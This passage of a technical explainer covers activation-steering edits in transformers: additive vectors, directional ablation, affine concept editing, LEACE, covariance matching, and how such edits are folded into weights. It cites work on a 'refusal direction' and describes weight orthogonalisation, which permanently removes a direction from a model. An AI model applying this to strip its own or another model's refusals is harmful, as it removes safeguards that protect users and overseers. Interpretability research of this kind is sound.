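# Activation edits that depend on the current activation: ablation, clamping, thresholds and norm-preserving steering

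## Activation edits, affine maps and weight changes

Activation steering changes what a trained language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate vectors of numbers it computes afresh for every piece of text. The model's weights stay the same. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a model, fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. They count it among steering's advantages that an operator can switch it off again, because the stored model is unchanged.

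Steering and fine-tuning overlap. Some activation edits have exactly the same effect as a small change to the stored weights, so an engineer could make that change once, save the file and delete the steering code. For other edits, no change to the weights gives exactly the same result. Whether an equivalent weight change exists depends on the edit's algebraic form and where in the network it acts.

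### The residual stream and the norm before each read

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. In GPT-2-XL, which is small by present standards, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token alone. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

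Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write one block as two additions. With h for a token's residual stream on the way in,

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where Attn also draws on the normalised vectors of earlier tokens. The first term on the right of each line, which travels past the layer untouched, is the skip connection. It causes a good deal of trouble later on.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, sort a block's weight matrices by whether they read from the stream or write to it. The reading matrices take the normalised stream as input. They are the query, key and value matrices of attention and the input matrix of the MLP (or two matrices, "gate" and "up", in gated designs). The writing matrices are the output matrices of attention and the MLP, which produce the vectors that are added to the stream. A block's other nonlinear steps,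 the softmax that sets the attention weights and the MLP's activation function, lie between a read and the following write.

Norm, in the equations above, stands between the stream and every reading matrix. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use the version called RMSNorm, as Vu and Nguyen note. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and only divides:

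RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries, g is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying h by any positive number α also multiplies its root mean square by α, RMS(αh) = α·RMS(h), so α cancels. For example, with gains of 1, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and (30, 40) has one of about 35.4, but both come out as (0.85, 1.13). A reading matrix therefore receives the direction of the stream but no information about its length. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output of RMSNorm lies on a single ellipsoid around the origin, whose shape depends only on g.

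In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because implementations add a small constant ε under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets ε to one millionth by default, which matters only for vectors close to zero.

The length of h still affects the model, because the norm acts only on the copy that enters the layer, while the skip connection carries the original h forward. If an edit doubles h, the next layer receives the same normalized input and computes the same output, but the model adds that output to a vector twice as long. The output therefore changes the vector's direction less, so from that layer on h points in a different direction than it would have without the edit.

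### Adding a vector, changing a bias, merging an adapter

An activation edit is a function T that replaces an activation vector h by T(h) during the forward pass, the run through the network that produces the next token. The place where it acts, meaning both the layer and the position within the block, is its site. The simplest edit adds the same vector v every time:

T(h) = h + v

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer for each prompt, multiplied the difference by a strength coefficient, and added the result to the stream while the model processed other text. When the text opened with a statement of hatred, the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of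 love. A wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL produced wedding words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Later methods mostly keep the addition and improve the vector. Contrastive Activation Addition, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, uses paired prompts with contrasting answers and takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

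Turner and colleagues say that their vectors act like "virtual bias terms". A linear layer takes an input x and returns Wx + b, where the matrix W and the bias vector b are stored in the model. Adding a steering vector v to the output gives Wx + b + v, which is what the layer would return if its stored bias were b + v. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) include this in a common formula for several kinds of intervention, in which a steering vector changes b and fine-tuning changes W, b, or both.

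A "virtual" bias is not always equivalent to a real one, which acts at every token. Turner and colleagues added their vector only at the token positions where they had lined up the "Love" and "Hate" prompts with the user's text. No weight change that treats all tokens alike can reproduce this, even though the vector is fixed. Inference-Time Intervention, a related method from the same year for making answers more truthful, adds its vector at all positions, which is equivalent to a stored bias.

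Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does to W roughly what a steering vector does to b. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices A and B beside it, so that the layer returns

W₀x + BAx

Hu and colleagues found that a rank r (the inner dimension of the product BA) of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where the full dimension is 12,288. After training, anyone can store W₀ + BA as a single matrix and run the model at its original speed. This merging works because LoRA places its two matrices in parallel with W₀ and puts no nonlinearity between them, as *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Older bottleneck adapters sit in series with the existing layers and contain a nonlinearity, so they have to stay in the network as additional layers. Hu and colleagues found that these adapters made a forward pass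 of GPT-2 medium 21% to 30% slower on single short inputs, with a far smaller slowdown on large batches.

LoRA changes the layer's output by BAx, which varies with the input x. A steering vector is the same for every input, so converting a LoRA adapter into one loses information. *First-Order Steering* (2026) does this conversion by choosing, for each target behaviour, the vector with the smallest mean squared error over a set of sampled activations, which is the average of BAx over that set. An edit can depend on its input even when it is made through a fixed weight change, as with a merged LoRA adapter.

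### Affine maps and the midpoint test

A linear layer computes an affine map, which is a function of the form Mh + c with a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector c. (People often call this "linear", which strictly means that c is zero.) Applying one affine map after another gives a third affine map, since multiplying out the brackets leaves one matrix and one vector. An affine edit next to a linear layer can therefore be folded into it, which means changing the stored weights so that the forward pass without the edit gives exactly what the edit would have given. Zhu and Khalili (2026) state in *WAQS* that a map can be folded into a linear layer if and only if it is affine.

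A formula can hide whether it is affine, so a test that needs only numbers is useful. Take two activations a and b, and the point halfway between them. For an affine edit,

T((a + b)/2) = M(a + b)/2 + c = ½(Ma + c) + ½(Mb + c) = ½T(a) + ½T(b)

If an edit is affine, editing the average of two activations gives the same result as averaging the two edited activations. One pair that fails this test proves that no M and c exist, but one pair that passes proves very little, because an edit may pass in one region and fail in another. If every pair passes, the edit is affine, unless it is a pathological function that nobody could write as a program.

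Suppose activations have two entries and the first tracks sentiment, positive for cheerful text and negative for gloomy text. The activations a = (4, 2) and b = (−2, 6) have midpoint (1, 4).

The first edit halves the sentiment entry and leaves the other unchanged. It sends a to (2, 2) and b to (−1, 6), whose average is (0.5, 4). Applying it to the midpoint of a and b also gives (0.5, 4). The edit always passes this test because it multiplies the activation by a fixed diagonal matrix with entries ½ and 1.

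The next edit caps sentiment at 2 by setting the first entry to 2 whenever it is higher. This sends a to (2, 2) and leaves b at (−2, 6), so the average of the two results is (0, 4). The midpoint of a and b is below the cap, so the edit leaves it at (1, 4). The two results differ, so capping is not an affine map. If a had been (1, 2), both points and their midpoint would have been under the cap, and we could not have learned this from the test.

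Thresholds and division by a norm can each prevent an edit from being affine. For example, suppose an edit rescales every nonzero vector to length 5. It leaves (3, 4) and (−3, 4) unchanged because they already have that length. An affine map that fixed both vectors would also fix their midpoint, (0, 4), but this edit stretches it to (0, 5).

### Dependence on the activation is not nonlinearity

Both the halving and the capping depend on the current activation. Halving changes the first entry of a by −2 and that of b by +1, so no single steering vector could make both changes. But only the capping is nonlinear in the sense that matters here. People easily confuse depending on the activation with being nonlinear, because the familiar contrast is between a fixed vector and something "adaptive", which sounds as though it must need code that runs at every token.

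The confusion does most harm with directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a chosen direction. The amount subtracted depends entirely on the size of that component, but the edit is still affine. It is the example above with the factor ½ replaced by 0.

Zhu and Khalili give a less obvious case. They train a probe, a small classifier on activations, to score how strongly an activation expresses a concept such as truthfulness. Their probe is quadratic:

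f(h) = hᵀPh + pᵀh + q

with P a symmetric matrix, p a vector and q a number. To steer, they move each activation in the direction in which the score rises fastest, the gradient, which is 2Ph + p. The direction differs from one activation to the next, and the probe itself is plainly nonlinear. But the edit is

T(h) = h + α(2Ph + p) = (I + 2αP)h + αp

where α sets the strength and I is the identity matrix, and that is affine. They prove as well that the method stops there. If a gradient edit of this kind is affine, the gradient is affine, so the second derivatives of the score are constant, so the score is at most quadratic. Any more complicated smooth probe brings back a computation at run time that, in their view, no engineering can remove. In their tests, which included truthfulness, the quadratic edit did as well as a constant vector or better.

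Edits therefore fall into three classes.

| Class | Form of T(h) | Change T(h) − h | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | h + v | v, the same for every h | additive steering |
| Value-dependent affine edit | Mh + c, with M not the identity | (M − I)h + c | directional ablation; the quadratic-probe edit; rotation by a fixed angle in a fixed plane |
| Non-affine edit | no single M and c will do | varies with h, not by one affine rule | capping; adding a vector only past a threshold; resetting the length |

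A constant shift is also affine, with M = I. Every non-affine edit is value-dependent, since an edit that always made the same change would be a constant shift. Edits that are trained rather than designed can also be affine or non-affine. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions two trained edits. ReFT learns a low-rank linear function of h, so it is affine. The alternative passes h through a narrow layer with a nonlinearity in the middle, so it is generally not affine.

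All of this describes only the edit at its site. The rest of the network responds nonlinearly, even to a constant shift. Adding v = (1, 0) to the activation (0, 1) turns its direction by 45 degrees, but adding it to (0, 10) turns the direction by less than 6. RMSNorm keeps only the direction, so the same shift has a large effect on one token and a small one on another. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, argues from this and from the nonlinearity of the MLPs that the stream's additive structure does not guarantee what an added vector will do in later layers. That is right, and it is a reason to judge steering by its results. It does not prevent folding an edit into the weights, because if the altered weights produce the same T(h) at the site, everything after the site runs as it would have with the edit.

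### What a static weight change could match

For any given edit, we can ask whether a static weight change could match it, and if so, at which sites and how closely. A static weight change is a single alteration of weights and biases that is the same for every input and token. The question matters in practice because an edit folded into the weights gives an ordinary model file that needs no special code to run, while an edit kept outside the weights is easier to switch off, or to apply to one user's request but not another's in the same batch. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that merged adapters are harder to apply selectively within a batch.

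The site of an edit matters because of the skip connection. Xu and colleagues list residual-stream states among the quantities that one can treat as the output of a single affine layer. This works for a constant shift v, which can be added to the bias of the last layer that wrote to the stream, but it fails for a value-dependent edit. The stream after an MLP is x + F(x), where x comes from the skip connection and F(x) from the MLP. An edit with matrix M turns this into Mx + MF(x). Changing the MLP's output matrix can produce MF(x) but leaves x unchanged. Adila and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that fine-tuning the output matrix keeps the x term fixed, while a linear edit to the whole stream changes both terms together, and that neither can in general reproduce the other. The x term is not small, since in the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output had between 40% and 70%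 of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. Some architectures add a further difficulty. Gemma 2 also normalises after attention and after the MLP, as Vu and Nguyen mention, so a writing matrix's output goes through another division by a norm before it reaches the stream.

Published claims of equivalence between steering and fine-tuning differ a lot in strength. Zhu and Khalili's folding is an identity, so it gives the same numbers up to rounding. Adila and colleagues' correspondence is first-order, so it holds for small changes and becomes less accurate as the changes grow. They also report that trained edits to the stream after each block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% of the parameters. That is a strong practical result, but it only shows that the benchmark scores are close, and two models can reach the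 same score while computing quite different things.

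## Removing a direction or fixing its value

With r a vector of length 1 along the chosen direction, directional ablation is the edit

T(h) = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h, called the projection of h onto r, is a number that measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the part of h that lies along r, which the edit subtracts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) made the method widely known. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists this method and additive steering as two popular ways to apply a steering vector.

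Suppose sentiment lies along r = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6·5 + 0.8·5 = 7, so the edit subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3, so the edit subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The amount subtracted depends on the activation, but both edits use the same fixed matrix, I − rrᵀ, with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Applying the edit again changes nothing because the projection is already zero. Since the edit is linear, it is a candidate for folding into the weights, which a later section works out.

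Subtracting the same 7r from every activation would reduce the projection of (5, 5) to zero but push that of (5, 0) to −4. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem in steering the tense and aspect of verbs. Subtracting the whole vector for the original tense or aspect often made steering worse, by 4% on average in Llama-8B and 12.5% in Qwen-7B. Removing only the projection mostly avoided this decline.

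Partial ablation removes a fraction λ of the component:

T(h) = h − λr(r·h)

With λ = ½ this is the halving edit from the previous section, and with λ above 1 it reverses the component's sign. Several directions can be removed together with T(h) = h − RRᵀh, where the columns of the matrix R are the directions. The columns must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, because ablating overlapping directions one after another does not remove them all. For example, with h = (5, 5) again, ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 5). Ablating (0.6, 0.8) from that gives (−2.4, 1.8), which again has a component along (1, 0).

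Ablation also shortens the activation. By Pythagoras, the new squared length is the old one minus (r·h)². In the example, (5, 0) shrinks from length 5 to 4, but (5, 5) shrinks from about 7.07 to 1. RMSNorm then rescales what is left, so the next reading matrix receives the remaining component of (5, 5) at about seven times the size it would have without ablation. The stream itself stays short, so the outputs of later layers have more weight in it. Ablation never lengthens the activation, though one direction among thousands would usually hold a smaller share of the length than in this two-entry example.

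### Finding the direction

The usual way to find a direction is to take the average activation of texts that express the concept and subtract the average activation of texts that do not. Contrastive Activation Addition uses this difference of class means, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls widely used. If cheerful texts average (7, 6) and gloomy texts average (4.6, 2.8), the difference is (2.4, 3.2). Dividing by its length, 4, gives the r used above.

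Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared the difference of means with four other ways of finding a sentiment direction, using templated film reviews, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction learned by logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. It had a similarity of 0.87 with a direction trained by distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction whose value most changes the model's answer when swapped between prompts.

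Directions that point roughly the same way can still differ a lot in effect. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the value along the trained direction between real review phrases flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the difference-of-means direction.

To test ablation, Tigges and colleagues used a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, and reviews that it already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the trained sentiment direction at every token and every layer cut accuracy to 62%. Ablating random directions changed it by less than 1%, so the drop was specific to the sentiment direction. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the model lost most of its ability to classify the reviews, but not all of it. Tigges and colleagues warn that a trained direction may overfit its dataset, and they suspect that the model also handles sentiment in ways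 they missed.

### The value left behind

Ablation sets the projection to zero, which may be far from the values the model normally produces. In the running example, the average projection is 9 for cheerful texts and 5 for gloomy ones. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, halfway between the two averages, so it is close to neutral. Ablation lowers the projection to 0. That is 5 below the gloomy average, which is itself only 4 below the cheerful average. Although the edit was meant to remove sentiment, it makes the activation gloomier than almost any text would.

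Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is common. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and most behaviours are typically present to some degree. A direction computed as the difference between two groups' mean activations cannot reveal the problem, because the subtraction removes whatever the groups have in common.

Researchers who switch off whole components of a network, such as attention heads, face the same choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model. The popular alternative is the component's mean over a set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that using the mean deletes information that varies across the texts and keeps what is constant.

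*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement value can do harm. It deletes information about the input, and it may also "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the activation. Every constant deletes the same information, so any difference in damage between constants comes from spoofing. Li and Janson searched for the least harmful constant for each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much extra loss as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of a component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.

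*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero in image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. The best value depends on the network and has to be found by testing.

Changing the value left behind takes one extra term. To fix the projection at a constant c,

T(h) = h − r(r·h) + cr

Fixing the projection at c multiplies the activation by the ablation matrix and adds a constant vector, so the edit is affine. Every activation then has the same projection, which carries no more information about the text than zero would. However, c can be a value that the later layers normally receive.

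Marshall and colleagues set the constant from the class means, in an edit that they call affine concept editing. Let μ₊ be the mean activation with the concept and μ₋ the mean without it, let d = μ₊ − μ₋, and let proj(x) stand for the part of x that lies along d. Then

T(h) = h − proj(h) + proj(μ₋) + αd

The first two terms are plain ablation. The third restores the level typical of texts without the concept, and the last moves the activation a chosen fraction α of the way from there to the level typical of texts with it. In the example, ablation takes (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6), restoring the baseline gives (3.8, 3.4), and adding the last term with α = 1 gives (6.2, 6.6), where the concept's level is 9, the average for cheerful texts. Unlike in additive steering, where α sets the size of the shift, α here sets the final level of the concept, so two prompts that start at different levels finish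 at the same one.

In tests on ten open-weight models, behaviour under affine concept editing depended more on α and less on the prompt than it did with an added vector alone, although the control was imperfect. The baseline mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier ones. Ablation without a baseline made it print strings of digits and word fragments, while the version with the baseline produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues write that "certain models" collapse in this way, but they show only this one and did not find ablation to be as strong an intervention in Llama 2, so there is little evidence of how common the failure is.

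The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) has since adopted the same baseline, the mean of the negative examples. This baseline works well for a topic, because the negative examples are texts about other things. It works less well for sentiment, because gloomy texts still express sentiment. For a concept with two opposite ends, the midpoint of the class means (7 in the example) or the mean of neutral texts is a better estimate of the value when the concept is absent.

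### LEACE: erasing a concept with the smallest change

The edits so far take a direction as given. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start instead from a guarantee and derive the edit from it. They want no linear classifier, meaning one that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, to predict the concept better than a constant guess does. They prove that this holds, for every convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. (Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses, are both convex.)

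The "if" half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which means that a classifier's average loss on each class, cheerful or gloomy, is at least the loss at that class's average score. For a linear classifier, the average score is the score of the average activation. If cheerful and gloomy texts have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and a classifier that always returned that score would do at least as well.

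Ablating the difference of means passes this test already, because it removes the only direction in which the two means differ. So do many other edits, including the useless one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that passes with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean activation μ.
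2. Whiten the result, by multiplying it by W = Σ^(−1/2). Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. After whitening, all directions vary equally and no two entries are correlated.
3. In these new coordinates, find the component that lies along the difference of the class means.
4. Undo the whitening of that component and subtract it from the original activation.

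For two classes whose means differ by δ, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the steps reduce to

T(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Directional ablation in the same notation is h − δ · [δᵀh] / [δᵀδ]. Ablation and LEACE both move the activation along δ and differ only in how far. LEACE subtracts the mean μ first, so the average activation doesn't change, and uses Σ⁻¹ to account for correlations between the activation's entries. Ablation is an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation to the nearest point on the plane perpendicular to δ. LEACE is generally an oblique projection, onto a plane that isn't perpendicular to δ.

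Belrose and colleagues give an example with four activations: (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first entry is unrelated to the concept, and the second is the first plus the concept's label, which is 1 or −1. Orthogonal ablation removes the label by setting the second entry to 0, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE removes it by setting the second entry equal to the first, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE's change is smaller because it preserves the part of the second entry that doesn't depend on the label.

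Their largest experiment erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA and Pythia language models. They applied LEACE to the normalised input of every block, fitting the layers in order because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. They fitted the edits on about four million automatically tagged tokens and measured how well the edited models predicted another four million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The fourth column shows the orthogonal method, SAL (spectral attribute removal), and the last column shows the loss from predicting tokens using only their overall frequencies.

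| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | SAL | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.24 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.16 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3.44 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 4.69 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing, so the models do rely on part of speech. LEACE also did much less damage than SAL. Belrose and colleagues take this to mean that LEACE is more surgical, but SAL lacks both the correction for correlations and the constant term that keeps the mean in place, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B ended up worse than a table of token frequencies, so it probably lost more than grammar.

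Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can also lengthen an activation. In early runs, the activations at certain layers grew without limit until the arithmetic failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have raised the overall variance, and the blend still equalises the class means.

The smallest change to the activations does not necessarily give the best control of behaviour. Marshall and colleagues found that using LEACE instead of plain ablation did not make their steering more consistent, and in many cases made it worse.

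### Matching means and covariances

Erasing a concept hides which class an activation belongs to, but it does not move activations from one class to the other. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out that a model might write more toxic text once it can no longer distinguish it from harmless text. They instead look for the smallest affine edit that makes activations of a source class resemble those of a target class.

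If only the means have to match, the answer is to add μ_target − μ_source to every source activation. This is ordinary additive steering, which until then had little theory behind it. If the covariances have to match as well, the edit needs a matrix:

T(h) = A(h − μ_source) + μ_target

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

where Σ_s and Σ_t are the covariance matrices of the source and target classes. With a single dimension, A is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose gloomy texts have sentiment projections with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and cheerful texts have mean 9 and standard deviation 2. A gloomy text at 6 is one standard deviation above its mean, so it goes to 11, one standard deviation above the cheerful mean. Matching the means alone would send it to 10.

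Both formulas are affine, but Singh and colleagues edit only activations that belong to the source class, so they need a rule to identify those activations at run time. In one experiment they used a small neural classifier, and in another they edited an activation only if it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean. Either rule is a gate, which makes the complete edit non-affine even when it only adds a constant vector to the activations it selects.

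Their main test used short biographies labelled with gender and with one of 28 professions. They took activations from Llama 2 7B, steered those of men towards those of women, and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the share of people in each profession whom the classifier labelled correctly. The average gap was 0.143 without any edit. Matching the means reduced it only to 0.139 and LEACE to 0.133, but matching both the means and the covariances reduced it to 0.085. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.3%.

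Singh and colleagues also steered GPT-2 large while it continued 10,000 harmless prompts. The share of continuations that an automatic scorer rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% when the edit matched only the mean, and to 9% when it matched both the mean and the covariance. Methods that needed extra training or gradients at run time reduced the share to as little as 2%. Singh and colleagues suggest that their edit may have done worse because they fitted it on the last token of complete sentences but applied it at every step of generation.

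### Nonlinear readers and correlated concepts

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit it. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. For example, if gloomy texts all had a projection of 0 and cheerful texts were split evenly between −1 and 1, both classes would have a mean of 0, so LEACE would change nothing. But squaring the projection would separate the classes perfectly. A transformer's MLPs are also nonlinear, so the model may still use a concept after a successful linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear function from detecting a concept without badly damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

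Correlation causes trouble even for linear readers. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for cheerful sentences and −1 for gloomy ones, and the second is 1 for sentences about holidays and −1 for all others. The model keeps the two concepts in separate entries. But in the fitting data, 90% of cheerful sentences and 10% of gloomy ones are about holidays, with equal numbers of each sentiment. The difference of means then points partly along the topic entry, and LEACE sends (s, t) to (0, t − 0.8s):

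| | Cheerful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | (0, 0.2) | (0, 1.8) |
| Other topics | (0, −1.8) | (0, −0.2) |

Cheerful and gloomy sentences now have the same average, so the guarantee holds. But the edit also changed the topic entry, which it was not meant to change, and for most sentences only a fifth of the topic signal remains. Anyone who knows the topic can also still tell the sentiment, since among holiday sentences 0.2 means cheerful and 1.8 means gloomy.

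He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, no edit can equalise the mean activations for one label's two values, both overall and within each value of the other label, and still leave the other label linearly readable. They applied LEACE to four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In every encoder, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute. The theorem concerns only means and labels, so it also applies to language models.

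Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on a dataset of biographies. The gap between women and men in the profession classifier fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations. Gender and profession are correlated in this dataset, and even if women and men have the same mean activation across all biographies, their means can still differ among nurses.

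## Which edits can be built into the weights exactly

### Next to a linear layer

Folding is simplest when the edit acts on the output of a linear layer. The layer computes Wx + b, and an affine edit then multiplies the result by M and adds c:

M(Wx + b) + c = (MW)x + (Mb + c)

An engineer can therefore store MW in place of W and Mb + c in place of b, and delete the edit. When the edit acts on the layer's input instead,

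W(Mx + c) + b = (WM)x + (b + Wc)

so W becomes WM and b becomes b + Wc.

A layer with no bias whose matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) sends x = (1, 2) to (5, 5). Ablating the previous section's sentiment direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), changes that output to (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying W by the ablation matrix I − rrᵀ gives a new matrix with rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6), which sends x directly to (0.8, −0.6). To hold the projection at 5, the average for gloomy texts, the layer also needs a bias of 5r = (3, 4), which makes the output (3.8, 3.4).

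Llama models have no bias vectors in their attention and MLP layers. Ablation doesn't need them because it adds no constant. Steering vectors, LEACE and edits that fix a projection all add one, so they require adding a bias to the model. Zhu and Khalili describe a model with an edit built into its weights as a standard checkpoint that needs no custom code, but when the edit adds a bias to a Llama model, this is true only if the software that loads the model file supports that bias.

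An edit to an activation has to be built into every matrix that takes that activation as input. For the normalised input of an attention layer, these are the query, key and value matrices. For the MLP's normalised input, Zhu and Khalili name only the "up" matrix. That is enough in a plain MLP, but in a gated one, such as Llama's, the "gate" matrix takes the same input and needs the same change. An edit to a single attention head's output changes only that head's block of columns in the attention output matrix, because this matrix multiplies the concatenated outputs of all the heads.

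If M is diagonal, an edit just after a norm can also go into the norm's gains, by multiplying each gain by the matching diagonal entry of M. RMSNorm has no offset to hold the constant c, so c must still go into the biases of the next matrices.

### One direction at every site

All of these activations come straight out of a weight matrix or go straight into one, but the residual stream does neither. *ReFT*, a 2024 paper on trained activation edits, calls the stream "weightless" for this reason. Suppose the stream holds x before some layer writes to it, and the layer then adds Wt + b, where t is the input to its writing matrix. Adding a constant vector v gives x + Wt + (b + v), so the shift fits into the bias of the last layer to write before the site. Putting it in an earlier layer's bias would also add v to the input of the layers in between. If the site comes before the first block, adding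 v to every row of the embedding matrix has the same effect, because the model looks up one row per token.

Ablation does change x. The edit is linear, so it acts on the two parts separately. Leaving out the bias, which behaves like another column of W,

T(x + Wt) = (x − r(r·x)) + (W − rrᵀW)t

Changing the writing matrix to W′ = W − rrᵀW takes care of the second part, but no stored matrix can change the first. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, solve this by ablating r after every write to the stream. Then x has already lost its component along r by the time this layer writes, so r·x = 0 and the first part is just x. What remains is

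T(x + Wt) = x + W′t

which is an ordinary layer with a different writing matrix. The argument starts at the embedding, where projecting the matrix removes r from every token's first vector, and then repeats for each layer in turn.

Arditi and colleagues list the matrices that have to change: the token embedding, the positional embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, along with any output biases. They call the procedure weight orthogonalisation because it makes every column of these matrices perpendicular to r. For any direction r, editing the weights this way gives exactly the same result as ablating r at run time, so measurements made with run-time ablation also describe the edited model.

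Suppose the embedding contributes (5, 0) and the first attention layer, given the edited stream, adds (0, 5). Ablating r from their sum, (5, 5), gives (0.8, −0.6). Ablating r from each contribution separately gives (3.2, −2.4) and (−2.4, 1.8), which add up to the same vector.

The projection can be fixed at a constant c, instead of at zero, by projecting every writer, as before, and adding cr once, to every row of the projected embedding matrix. The component of x along r then starts at c and stays there, as it does under the activation edit, because later layers write nothing along r. Adding cr at every layer would raise the projection to 2c, 3c and so on. Because the constant is stored in the embedding, a model without bias vectors doesn't need any added. Affine concept editing can be built into the weights the same way, provided it uses one direction and one target value at every site.

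Scaling down the matrices that write to the residual stream does not exactly reproduce partial ablation. The proof for full ablation depends on the second ablation having nothing left to remove, but halving a component twice leaves a quarter of it. Suppose the embedding contributes 8 along r and no later layer adds to it. Halving the component after each of three writes leaves 1, while halving the corresponding part of every writing matrix leaves 4, because the embedding's contribution is halved only once.

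Some models use the same matrix for input and output. *Gemma* (2024) explains that the first Gemma models use the token embedding as the output matrix, which scores the next token from the final stream. Projecting the embedding therefore changes the output matrix too. This matters because the last norm multiplies the stream by its gains, which can bring back a component along r that the original output matrix would have used. For an exact match, the engineer has to store two copies of the matrix and project only the one at the input.

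### Where the match breaks

Suppose the edit ablates r at only one site, halfway through the model. Projecting r out of all the weights that write to the residual stream up to that point would remove r at that site, but the earlier layers would also run without r. This matches ablating r at every site up to that depth, not at the one site alone.

Changing the later reading matrices does not work either, because of the norm. With gains of 1, a reading matrix W should receive

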